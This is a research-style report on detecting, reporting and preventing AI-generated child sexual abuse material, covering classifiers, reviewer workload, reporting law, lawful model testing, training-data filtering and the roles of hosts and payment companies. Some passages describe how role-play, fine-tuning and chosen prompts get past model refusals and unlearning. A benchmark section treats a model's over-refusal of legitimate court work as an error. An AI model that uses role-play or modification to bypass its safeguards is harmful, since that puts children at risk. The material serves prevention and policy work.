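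Operators cannot easily tell in advance how accurate a text classifier will be. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that companies widely use child-safety classifiers but do not document them in a standard way. ROOST develops free safety tools and has campaigned for better documentation.

General safety tests are only a partial guide. Abdelnasser and colleagues put 8,270 harmful prompts to Arabic language models, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. A model's average score could hide a decline in one category of harm, and its results in standard Arabic did not predict how its behaviour would change in dialect. The study tested chatbots, not filters, but a filter's average accuracy could mislead in the same way. An operator would learn more by labelling a sample of its own conversations, in every language its customers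 use, and measuring the classifier's errors.

### Cases that depend on context

A model can read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Some content about children can only be judged with a lot of context, and some also needs a carefully worded rule. A service would have to test the rules suggested below on its own conversations.

| Case | What the check needs to read | What the rule should specify |
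|---|---|---|
| A character labelled adult but described as a child | The full description, opening message and portrait | The overall portrayal decides, whatever the label gives as the age; a small build or youthful face is not enough by itself |
| An age that emerges over many messages | The full conversation, or a stored record of every age mentioned | An age given earlier still applies; what matters is how old the character is in the sexual scene |
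| Fiction about abuse | The surrounding scene and the user's recent requests | A story may refer to abuse but may not describe a child sexually |
| A survivor describing abuse | The messages before and after, and the chatbot's reply | The user may recount what happened; the chatbot may not turn it into a sexual scene |
| Education and prevention | Usually just the question and answer | The chatbot may explain how to recognise and prevent abuse, without sexualised detail or help in gaining access to a child |

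Rereading the whole conversation after every new message soon takes a lot of computation. In a chat with 400 messages of 50 words each, a classifier that reads each message once reads 20,000 words, while one that rereads everything after each new message reads about 4 million, or 200 times as many. The service would need less computation if it stored a short record of each character's age and gave it to the classifier with the latest messages. It could then reread the full chat only when the conversation turns sexual and someone's age is unclear.

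Messages and replies need different rules because survivors may describe their own abuse. Several safeguard models use a standard category covering responses that "enable, encourage, or depict" the sexual abuse of minors. Applied to a user's message, the word "depict" could cover a woman's description of being abused when she was nine. Flagging her message is harmless if it only prompts a closer check of the reply, but closing her account would be cruel. The service has a different duty to a child who describes ongoing abuse. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to refer cases of imminent harm to the emergency services and to tell the child how to contact them.

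Even with a perfectly accurate classifier, people would disagree about what fiction to allow. The rule in the table would exclude some passages that a serious novelist might write. A sexual role-play service can reasonably exclude them, since novelists can write them elsewhere, but a general writing tool might use a narrower rule.

### Known images and new ones

Hash matching is the oldest automatic check for images. An ordinary hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. IWF's *Separating fact from fiction* points out that computers use such codes widely, for example to secure passwords and check that a file has not changed. Changing a single pixel gives the file a completely different code, so an ordinary hash finds only exact copies.

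Perceptual hashing calculates the code from what the picture looks like, so a resized or compressed copy gets almost the same code as the original. The operator chooses how close two codes must be for the software to count the pictures as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures, as happened when Amazon scanned its training data.

Matching also requires a list of codes to compare against. OpenAI's guide recommends lists from NCMEC and from the IWF, whose *Image Intercept* service is designed for small businesses without much technical expertise. NCMEC keeps a separate list for AI-generated material, so hash matching can find an AI-generated image that someone has already reported and others are now sharing. It cannot find an image that a companion app has just made, and with text it could at most recognise an exact copy of a character description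 that the service had already removed.

Detecting new images therefore requires a classifier. On its own products, OpenAI uses hash matching for known images and a classifier made by Thorn for uploads that may be new. A companion service should run a classifier on portraits, users' photos and every picture its software generates before anyone sees it.

### OpenAI's image classifier

An operator cannot easily test an image classifier, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. It has to rely on what the developer publishes. Until recently, developers published very little. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. According to ROOST, this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

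NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases, access to which is tightly controlled. The card from OpenAI (2026) defines the categories and describes additional internal signals for severe types of abuse. The classifier also flags images that may be AI-generated. Approved organisations can use it for free.

The main result comes from images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the same estimate. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, and the abusive share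 would rise from 10% to 19%. The classifier would save reviewers a lot of time, but this result is not evidence that it catches more abuse.

Three partner companies also tried the classifier. Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures are shares of what the classifier flagged, and the third is a share of what it should have flagged, so they are not directly comparable. SafetyKit's result is probably the most relevant to companion services, because so many of their characters are drawn.

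The classifier works much less well for some children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight that it detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They also object that American racial categories do not measure what people look like, so the figures may hide further differences. One of them works for ROOST, which helped connect the classifier to ROOST's review software, so their praise for OpenAI is not entirely independent.

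According to ROOST, the card also says that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video. A companion service that generates short films of its characters would need a different tool to check them. Other developers' classifiers may have the same weaknesses or worse ones, but customers cannot check because those developers do not publish comparable figures.

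### Why most flags can be wrong

The model card also explains that a classifier's flags can be much less reliable on a real service than in a test, because abusive content is usually rare. The table below uses invented numbers for a service with one million conversations, a classifier that detects 90% of the abusive ones, and a reviewer who needs two minutes per flag.

| Abusive conversations | Innocent conversations flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Time to review all flags |
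|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 363 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 63 hours |
| 50,000 | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 82.6% | 1,817 hours |

In the first row, the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of innocent conversations. But there are 999 innocent conversations for every abusive one, so false flags outnumber correct ones by eleven to one, and only about 8% of flags are correct. If a developer tested the same classifier on a collection in which half the conversations were abusive, 98.9% of its flags would be correct. Both percentages would be accurate, but only the 8% figure would help the operator decide how many reviewers to hire.

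Nobody knows which row is closest to a real uncensored service. The third row is included because abuse may be far more common on some services. In UpGuard's small sample from misconfigured servers, five of 108 role-play scenarios involved children. On a service like that, most flags would be correct, so the operator would have little reason to cite false alarms as grounds for not checking.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the service does after a flag. Withholding one reply is a minor nuisance, so a service could do it automatically even at the 1% rate. Banning 9,990 people who did nothing wrong, or reporting them to the police, would be indefensible. A sensible service would therefore block replies at a fairly low score, but have a person review the flag before it closes an account or sends a report.

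### What review costs a two-person company

If the million conversations in the first row took place in one month, the two owners of a small company would need a total of 363 hours to review the flags, more than they would normally work between them in that month. A review may also take longer than the estimated two minutes when the conversation is a long role-play and the decision depends on an age mentioned early on.

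A second automatic check would reduce the amount of human review. If a safeguard model reread the 10,890 flagged conversations and kept the flag on 95% of the abusive ones and 10% of the others, the owners would have 1,854 conversations to review, which would take about 62 hours. Nearly half of these would be abusive. But the two checks together would miss 145 abusive conversations, compared with 100 for the first check alone.

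Few two-person companies have a million conversations a month. At 10,000 a month, the first classifier alone would produce about 109 flags, which would take less than four hours to review. Review work grows with the number of conversations, but a service that charges its customers should also have more money for reviewers as it grows. The platform in Paris with nearly 400 users could probably afford to review its flags, and its developer was already reading his users' chats.

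The software need not cost much either. ROOST offers a free program called Coop, which gives reviewers a queue of flagged material, records their decisions and sends reports to NCMEC. OpenAI approves organisations for its classifier only if they can review and report what it finds, and Coop would let a small company do both. The company would still need someone to install the program and run it on a server.

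Reviewing is also distressing. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material, and OpenAI's guide advises companies to train and support reviewers and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure. A large company can rotate its reviewers, but in a two-person company the same two people see everything, and they may have no training.

Better classifiers don't necessarily reduce the amount of abuse that human reviewers see. A tool that flags 48% fewer images but finds the same number of abusive ones spares reviewers only innocent pictures. To reduce reviewers' exposure to abuse, a service has to act on some flags without anyone opening the file, or blur pictures until a reviewer needs the detail. Having several people confirm each decision would make mistakes rarer but expose more people to the material.

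### Reporting what reviewers find

American companies must by law report CSAM to the CyberTipline once they find it. Companies elsewhere may have to report to a national hotline or the police. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies register before their first case and decide by then who reviews reports, who handles urgent cases and who may close an account.

A useful report helps investigators find the person responsible and any child in danger. It should include details, such as the user's internet address and device identifiers, that show which police force should receive it. The company should also keep its own records in case officers ask for more. Many reports do not meet this standard, including most of those that Character.AI's owner filed in 2025.

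In the United States, NCMEC and the police may need a warrant to open a reported file if only software at the company examined it, and this could delay the rescue of a child. Courts have treated NCMEC as an agent of the government, so constitutional limits on searches apply to it. Techdirt explains that NCMEC and the police may repeat a search that a private company has already made independently. The operator therefore has a reason to have a person review files before reporting them, despite the distress this causes.

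Reports should also indicate whether an image appears to be AI-generated, because investigators otherwise have to work it out themselves. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) says Google now adds this information automatically. In 30 days its classifiers tagged about 50,000 files as likely AI-generated, roughly 6% of those analysed, and about 11% of Google's 53,000 reports to NCMEC contained at least one such file. Companies had previously left most of these files for NCMEC's staff to label. Google presents the tag as extra information, not a final judgement, and an investigator who treated it as final might overlook a real child.

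Text-only role-play is harder to report. The IWF's remit covers only visual material, while Australia's definition of child sexual exploitation material includes text, so an operator has to find out what its own country's authorities will accept. Some services apparently don't report at all. Of the four that eSafety questioned, two did not say they reported child sexual exploitation material to NCMEC or any enforcement authority. Character.AI told the regulator that it reported known abuse material in users' prompts, but it did not report new material there.

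### Privacy, and models that run at home

All of these checks use software to scan conversations that users may consider intimate. According to University of Bristol research described in Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, someone could also later reuse data collected for child protection to analyse private communications or restrict free speech. An operator can reduce this risk by checking only for sexual content about children, deleting the results for conversations it does not flag, and limiting who can open the results for those it does.

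Where the checking takes place also affects customers' privacy. A service that sends every message to an outside classifier gives another company a copy of its customers' fantasies. It can avoid this by running an open-weight safeguard model on its own servers. For images, Google has a version of its classifier that accepts a numerical summary of each picture instead of the picture itself, which the Tech Coalition describes as more private and faster.

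None of these checks work when someone runs a model on their own computer, because no company receives the messages. A service that scans for CSAM may later detect images made at home if the user uploads them, and police may find them if they seize the computer. Written role-play may never leave the machine, so the only safeguards are those the developer built into the model before releasing it.

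## Can model developers test for the problem and prevent it before release?

Developers usually test a safeguard by asking the model in many different ways for something it should refuse, then fixing whatever gets through. If a test for child abuse images gets through, it produces illegal material, and in many countries the tester commits an offence. Developers therefore rely on lawful substitutes, each of which shows only part of how well a safeguard works. If they release the model's weights, other people can undo many of the tested safeguards.

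### Who may test

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what different groups in the United States may do with photorealistic abuse images.

| Group | Hold abuse images | Use hash lists | Train a model on the images | Generate new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
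| Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most direct test is to try to generate CSAM with the model. Only the police are allowed to do this, and Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or technical expertise. Developers have the expertise, but *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the United States even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever its purpose. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* confirms that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test for this. Some developers test related but lawful subjects, and others avoid the topic entirely.

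The UK has decided to make an exception for authorised testers. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give them a defence when they investigate whether someone built or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary system can create it. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has a defence only once ministers have made the regulations with Parliament's approval and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. A company would need to confirm both before starting.

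The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, set fees, and impose fines on testers who break the conditions. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office argues that developers currently cannot tell when their safeguards fail, and that the details belong in regulations because the technology changes quickly. The Act allows testing but does not require it, so developers who do not want to know whether their safeguards fail can choose not to apply. Hobbyists who strip refusals from models also have little reason to apply.

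The scheme could also cover chatbots. The government's original proposal dealt only with image generators, but the minister, Lord Hanson, explained in a letter that the new version extends to other kinds of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming. The Act's list of offences includes publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages over a public network, and either offence might involve only text. A British developer who tests whether a chatbot will write sexual role-play about a child might therefore need the defence too.

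### Testing related subjects

According to Tech Policy Press, Thorn proposes testing two lawful subjects separately instead. If a model can draw both children and naked adults, Thorn suggests treating it as able to draw sexual images of children. Kale and colleagues checked this reasoning with harmless features. They trained an image model on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, none of which showed both, and the model could then draw blonde people wearing glasses. They call this "concept fusion".

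The substitute test gives some idea of what a model can do, but not of how often its safeguards would prevent it. It is even less useful for chatbots. Nearly all of them would fail, because almost any capable language model can write about a child and can write a sex scene between adults. A developer needs to know whether a chatbot will combine the two when a user asks.

### Inspecting a model without generating anything

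Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn tried a different approach, which MIT publicised in July 2026. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes it as a test for harmful capabilities. Suriyakumar and colleagues make a narrower claim in the paper itself, that their method detects whether someone trained an add-on (a small file that adjusts an image model) directly on abuse images.

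Image generators of this type start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. The audit loads an add-on, gives the model random noise without any text prompt, and records the activity in selected internal layers at each step. It never converts the result into a picture. In the simplest version, it then averages the recordings:

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) × Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the add-on, νⱼ is one of *m* samples of noise, and Hₜ is the internal activity at step *t* of *T*. The result, Φ, is a list of numbers describing how the model behaves with that add-on. A classifier learns from labelled examples which lists belong to add-ons trained on abuse images.

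For the main test, the researchers used add-ons for three image models. They collected around 1,000 from a public platform, some for ordinary pictures and some for adult sexual content. Authorised organisations gave them access to another 126 specialised for CSAM, and they never handled the images used to make these. The fourth column below is calculated from their results.

| Image model | Abuse add-ons tested | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged |
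|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0 | 15% | under 1% |
| Second | 34 | 0 | 8% | under 1% |
| Third | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.2% |

Despite the 100% accuracy in this test, there were so few abuse add-ons that the true miss rates could be as high as those in the fourth column (at the 95% confidence level), even if the add-ons were a random sample of those in circulation. They probably were not, since they were the ones that authorised organisations happened to have. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they are not claiming near-perfect detection in real use.

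The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult-content add-ons. Some of these flags may be correct, because the add-ons' makers could have included abuse images in the training data. This is hard to check, because generating a picture to test an add-on risks committing a crime. If a model host received 100,000 ordinary add-ons a month and wrongly flagged 4.2% of them, its staff would have 4,200 false alarms to resolve each month.

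The method did withstand one kind of disguise, though others may be more effective. The researchers rescaled the add-ons' raw numbers in a way that left their behaviour unchanged. The method's chance of ranking a random adult-content add-on above a random ordinary one was 92% before the change and 94% after it. For a classifier that reads the raw numbers directly, the chance fell from 92% to 83%.

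The audit does not cover abilities that arise from merging models or combining several add-ons. It also can't be applied directly to chatbots, because it relies on image generators starting from noise, while language models start from text. Even for images, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) still lists this kind of detection as an open problem, and notes that a reliable method would spare investigators from having to generate and view the material.

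### Testing chatbots with lawful text

Testers can also use text that is already public, such as court decisions in cases of sexual offences against children, which have to describe the offences. According to the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), Wuhrmann and colleagues (2026) use published Swiss court decisions as test material. This lets testers see how a model handles the subject without asking it to invent anything.

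*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gives an example of instructions for a model used in court work. They tell the model that it is an assistant at Switzerland's highest court, that disturbing material is a legitimate part of the job, and that it should translate or summarise each document faithfully, without refusing or toning it down.

This test counts a refusal as a mistake, so an uncensored model might well get a perfect score. Developers therefore need to pair it with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Together, the two tests could show whether a model distinguishes abuse from legitimate discussion of abuse or just avoids the subject. This distinction also matters for prevention, because repeated refusals give courts and police officers a good reason to look for an uncensored model.

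CAREBench, a benchmark that Krishna-Kumar and colleagues published in June 2026, tests for risks that arise before any abuse takes place. Four of its twelve risk areas concern children who use a chatbot, and the other eight concern people who want help to harm a child. Three language models grade each answer from 1 to 5. They ignore fictional framing, so a grooming script gets the same score whether the user asks for it directly or as part of a story. This makes the benchmark more relevant to role-play than tests that use only direct requests.

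The grades involve some judgement. A second parent rated 30 of the items used to calibrate the grading and agreed with the first parent 78% of the time. One of the three judges, GPT-5.4, was also among the models being graded. The benchmark counts how often a model fails without weighing how bad each failure is. A developer could run it on every new version of a model, but it leaves out requests for sexual content about children, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the model would refuse them.

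### Testing the finished service

A company may fine-tune a well-tested model and then have it play a character, and either step can change how the model responds. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 popular platforms. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for the general-purpose models used as a baseline.

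This study defined "unsafe" very broadly. Its 16 categories include toxic language, defamation, fraud, risky financial practices and common misconceptions, but not child sexual abuse. A judging model rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or higher counting as unsafe. The study did not count adult content against characters who were meant to produce it.

Other choices probably raised the figure. Wei and colleagues used the harder questions from an existing benchmark. They also asked each character every question twice and judged both answers together, so the character had two chances to fail. The 65.1% therefore does not estimate how often users see unsafe replies, let alone illegal ones. The gap between the platforms and the baseline is more informative than either number alone.

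Wei and colleagues suggest that the platforms may have weakened their models' safeguards by fine-tuning the models for less restricted dialogue. Role-play may also contribute, since people use it to get around refusals. In either case, a developer's test of the original model doesn't reliably predict how the finished service will behave, so the company that runs the service needs to test it again with its own characters.

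There may be too many characters to test them all. Wei and colleagues trained a model to predict which characters are less safe, using details such as their age, occupation, personality and relationship to the user. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of flagged characters that were less safe with the share of less safe characters that the model flagged. A service could use a similar tool to decide which new characters to test first.

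### Safeguards in the training data

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning to depict abuse by keeping CSAM out of its training data. They avoid websites known to carry it, compare the remaining images with hash lists of known CSAM, and run classifiers to find material not yet on those lists. This is worth doing whatever its effect on the model, because no company should build a product from records of children's abuse.

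It is less clear how far cleaning the training data prevents a model from producing new abuse images. Detection is imperfect, and Kale and colleagues leave open whether removing, for example, 99.9% of the abuse material would be enough. Even removing all of it might not be enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, which is known as concept fusion.

Some developers therefore try to keep depictions of children apart from sexual content, usually by removing one or the other from the training data. Kale and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Cretu and colleagues that tested partial removal, using glasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. Even with 94% of the images of children removed, image models could still generate images of children wearing glasses. Glasses are a much simpler feature than nudity, so the result may not apply exactly, but it suggests that removing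 most of the images is not enough.

Removing a subject completely from the training data can make a model worse at legitimate tasks. An image model trained without pictures of children can't illustrate a school textbook, and one trained without nudity may draw anatomy badly. The problem is greater for language models, which learn from novels, news reports and medical advice where both childhood and sex appear for good reasons. A strict filter would also remove survivors' accounts of their own abuse. Kale and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which filtering reduced harmful abilities in language models, but their own analysis covers only images, and they describe no test of whether filtering prevents sexual writing about children.

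Once a model's weights are public, filtering the training data has an advantage over refusal training because users would have to teach the model an ability it never learned, rather than just remove its refusals. But anyone with the weights can try to do this, and offenders already fine-tune image models on abuse images. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who lack the skill, patience or material to retrain the model.

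### Refusals, licences and resistance to modification

Refusal training works reasonably well as long as nobody alters the model, but Lin and colleagues found that it often does not survive modification. Refusals are still worth improving because they protect customers of any business that runs the original version, but they do little to restrain an operator who wants a model without them.

Unlearning tries to remove a subject from a trained model. Some versions need only a written description of the subject, so the developer does not have to handle abuse images. However, carefully chosen prompts can recover the removed subject, and Suriyakumar and colleagues cite many studies that found weaknesses in unlearning when the weights are open. Kale and colleagues call retraining the model without the harmful data the gold standard, but this can be prohibitively expensive.

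A more ambitious idea is to make the model resist modification. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed training "self-destructing" models, whose performance deteriorates if someone later fine-tunes them for a forbidden task. Other researchers have since tried similar methods on image generators.

Developers often need examples of the forbidden task to train a defence, and the law makes this difficult. Kale and colleagues also point out that few defences exist against add-ons, which offenders commonly use. A useful defence would have to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on children and sexual content together while still allowing fine-tuning on each subject separately, and researchers have barely explored this. For a chatbot, the defence would also have to keep working after someone edits the weights directly.

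Kale and colleagues regard resistance to harmful fine-tuning as one of the most urgent problems, because most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open models. They also respond to the objection that child safety needs only more consistent use of existing techniques, arguing that legal limits on data and testing rule out many of the usual methods. Their argument is convincing for image models, but the objection is stronger for commercial chatbots, because text filters already exist and some services don't check everything their models generate.

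Licence terms can forbid sexual content about children, but they do not change the model, and many services already seem to ignore them.

### How much risk did Apertus 1.5 add?

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of language models from a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Its October 2026 technical report describes an unusually open release that includes the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what the models learned from. The models can read images but produce only text.

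Anyone who downloads the models from the project's pages must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and the project can later contact them about updates. This is more than many developers do. But the licence is permissive, so a modified copy could circulate elsewhere among people who never accepted the policy.

Before releasing Apertus, the team manually tested how the models handled requests related to sexual abuse, including child sexual abuse. Xu and colleagues report that refusals had improved. They also compared a modified copy of Apertus with modified models already available and found that it was no more compliant.

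The comparison addresses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. An operator looking for an uncensored model already had thousands to choose from, so withholding Apertus would probably not have stopped any companion service. On this narrow point, the comparison is reasonable evidence for release.

However, a model's usefulness for abuse depends on more than compliance. Two models might agree to the same requests while one writes far more convincing scenes. Apertus 1.5 can take in 262,144 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, four times as many as its predecessor, which would help it stay consistent through a long role-play. The project also aims to cover many languages, and a new model could add more risk in a language that existing uncensored models handle badly. Because the models can read images, a user might upload a photograph of a real child and ask for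 text about it. Other models may have these abilities too, but comparing compliance doesn't measure them.

If existing modified models already agree to nearly everything, a new model also cannot score much worse on this measure, however capable it is. Every developer could then pass the same test, and the models available to abusers would keep improving even though no single release seemed to add risk. The result also depends on the older models remaining available. If hosts removed them, a modified copy of Apertus would add more risk.

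This doesn't mean the project should have kept the weights private, since open models have real benefits and the added risk may well be small. A fuller assessment would also compare how well modified models write in several languages and in long conversations. To test for sexual content about children, testers would have to use lawful substitutes or an authorised scheme like the one the UK is setting up.

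### What companies have promised

The best-known voluntary commitments are the "Safety by Design" principles, which Thorn developed with All Tech Is Human, another non-profit. They cover how generative AI is developed, released and maintained. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports on eleven companies' progress between April 2024 and April 2025. The companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The table shows what five of the eleven reported about their training data.

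| Company | What it reported | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google | It filtered data at several stages, and in 2025 it found CSAM in training datasets and reported it to NCMEC | How much it found |
| Anthropic | It was still setting up hash matching, and had begun to filter sexual content out of images from the web | When the checks would be complete |
| Meta | It filtered all data except sets that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with standard safeguards | How well those platforms' safeguards worked |
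| Mistral AI | It had checked all its datasets and removed all nudity from images | How accurate its classifiers were |
| Metaphysic, a film-effects company | It separated children from sexual content, which its software recognised with about 95% accuracy | How accurately it estimated ages, beyond saying that this was harder |

Google's discovery is the clearest evidence that these checks do some good, because Google removed the material before training. Metaphysic's figures show how hard it is to separate images by sexual content and age. In a collection of a million pictures, 95% accuracy would mean 50,000 mistakes about sexual content, plus any mistakes about age. The company found no CSAM in its own data, which is unsurprising because the data came from film studios that had warranted it was legal.

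The companies reported all of this themselves, and Thorn states that it did not audit or confirm any of it. Some companies answered a survey, while others only provided links to reports they had already published. Thorn looked for gaps between promises and actions only at companies that agreed to this. On training data, it identifies no gap at two platforms for image models, but neither trains its own models, so neither had any data to clean. Thorn offers no such analysis for Anthropic, Google or Meta.

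Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024), the earliest progress report, covered fewer companies but was more revealing. It graded Metaphysic and one model host on nine commitments each. Of the 18 grades, five were "no current gaps" and seven were "some progress". The companies had not started on three of the remaining commitments, and the other three did not apply. If all eleven companies were graded this way, and someone other than Thorn checked the grades, outsiders could see which companies were keeping their promises. Thorn is not fully independent, because it helped write the principles and supplies detection software.

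The commitments also do little to address uncensored chatbots. The promise to address the risk of training on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content applies only to image, video and audio generators, so a company could keep it and still train a language model on sexual stories about children. Anthropic, one of the signatories, does not release open-weight models. The eleven signatories include no Chinese developers and none of the hobbyists who remove models' refusals and publish the results.

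## What can services, hosts and payment companies do to prevent abuse?

A commercial service built on an open-weight model depends on other companies to distribute the model, run it, list the app, keep the website online and process payments. Any of these companies can withdraw its help. Usually only the service and its inference provider can read the conversations, so the others have to rely on reports, public pages and their own tests.

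### Rules for characters, accounts and age

A companion service can start by allowing only adult characters. The Paris developer lists all the characters on his platform as over 18, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. But a user can change a character's age partway through a story, so the rule has to apply to the chat as well as to the character's description.

A service that lets customers create characters can keep each new one private until it passes review. The Bureau examined dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found that some were trying to attract young users with characters built around incest, bullying and coercion. Many of the platforms claimed to have robust safety policies. A quick review would have caught these themes, because the creators advertised them openly.

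Banning an account achieves little if the same person can open another with a new email address. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that banned users try to return, and describes a team that looks for them. A small operator could at least refuse payment cards that banned customers have used, although this would not affect people who only use the free version.

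A tick-box age check stops only children who answer honestly. For a stricter check, a service can require an identity document or a credit card, or estimate the customer's age from a photograph. The operator in Romania expected such checks to drive users away, and he may be right as long as his competitors don't have them. Customers also have reason to be wary of sending a passport scan to a business like the one in Paris, which promised private conversations that its owner could read. An outside company could do the check instead and tell the service only whether the customer is an adult.

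The timing of the age check matters too. The Paris platform gives users ten free messages a day, so if it checked ages only when people paid, a child could have a sexual conversation before any check.

### Sharing signals through Lantern

Someone banned from one service can join another. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme helps companies notice this. According to its *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, a company that detects child sexual exploitation acts on its own platform and can then share a signal, such as an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Other members investigate whether the signal relates to anything on their own services and decide what to do.

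Lantern's 31 members shared nearly a million signals in 2025. These contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, or about one action for every 13 signals. The Tech Coalition's more prominent figure of over 350,000 actions covers the whole period since the programme began. A correct signal leads to no action if the person it concerns has no account elsewhere, so the low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that most signals were wrong.

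OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, Newsroom America reported in November 2026. Small uncensored services seem unlikely to join, since membership is voluntary and companies have to qualify. But if a social media company found that a chatbot site was displaying abuse images, it could share the site's address through Lantern, and other members could block links to it. Members need to investigate each signal themselves, or one company's mistake could get an innocent person banned from several services.

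### Model hosts

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content involving minors or made without consent. However, Lin and colleagues report that it does not proactively restrict uncensored models and intervenes only when users report them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how a journalist sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes, including of teenage celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of the models.

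Portnoff and Simpson report that companies taking part in Safety by Design removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery. This suggests that hosts can find and remove such models, but the figure is hard to assess because the companies reported it themselves, as they did the rest of their progress.

Hugging Face also lets people run apps on its website through a feature called Spaces. It can shut these apps down, which gives it more control over them than it has over downloaded files. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the technology watchdog AI Forensics asked nine highly ranked image-editing apps on Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. In a separate review of nearly 500 apps, it found evidence that 3% checked the images they produced, and none checked users' requests.

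The researchers also published their own apps to see what people would ask for. They did not advertise the apps as sexual, but 73% of the requests were sexual. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 5% of all requests, involved a minor. These figures are for image editing rather than chatbots, and people looking for sexual tools may try many apps in a row, which could inflate the percentages. Still, a host would find it hard to argue that abuse of an ordinary-looking image editor is too rare to plan for.

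US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the audit two days after its publication. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites press reports that the company had admitted a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce nonconsensual sexual images.

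Hugging Face hosts thousands of apps written by different people. Checking every request to them may well be impractical, but testing each app occasionally with a lawful picture is much easier. Hugging Face could hide or suspend apps that fail until their developers add a filter. It would still need to respond to reports, because a developer could design an app to pass the test without filtering other requests.

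### Inference providers

OpenAI's policy for apps that use its closed models shows what an inference provider can do. When OpenAI sees an app's user trying to generate or upload CSAM, it notifies the developer, who can then ban the user. If such attempts persist and the developer fails to deal with them, OpenAI bans the developer.

The policy also prohibits sexual role-play involving minors. OpenAI says it bans people who try to get its models to write sexual stories about children, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. An inference provider that runs open-weight models could adopt the same rules, since it also receives every message. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of developers the company has warned or banned, so it is unclear how often OpenAI enforces these rules.

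A service that loses its provider can look for one that specialises in uncensored models, or rent computers and run the model itself. Both take some work, and renting computers may cost a small service more than paying per message, but neither is difficult enough to stop a determined operator.

### App stores, web hosts and payment companies

Companies further from the conversations can still make a service harder to find or less profitable.

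| Company | What it can withdraw | How the service might respond |
|---|---|---|
| App store | The app and its updates | Send customers to a website |
| Directory of AI tools | The listing | Promote itself on forums |
| Advertising or social media company | Adverts, promotional posts and accounts | Pay influencers or open new accounts |
| Web host or domain registrar | The server or web address | Move to another company, perhaps abroad |
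| Payment company | Card payments | Accept cryptocurrency or earn money from adverts |

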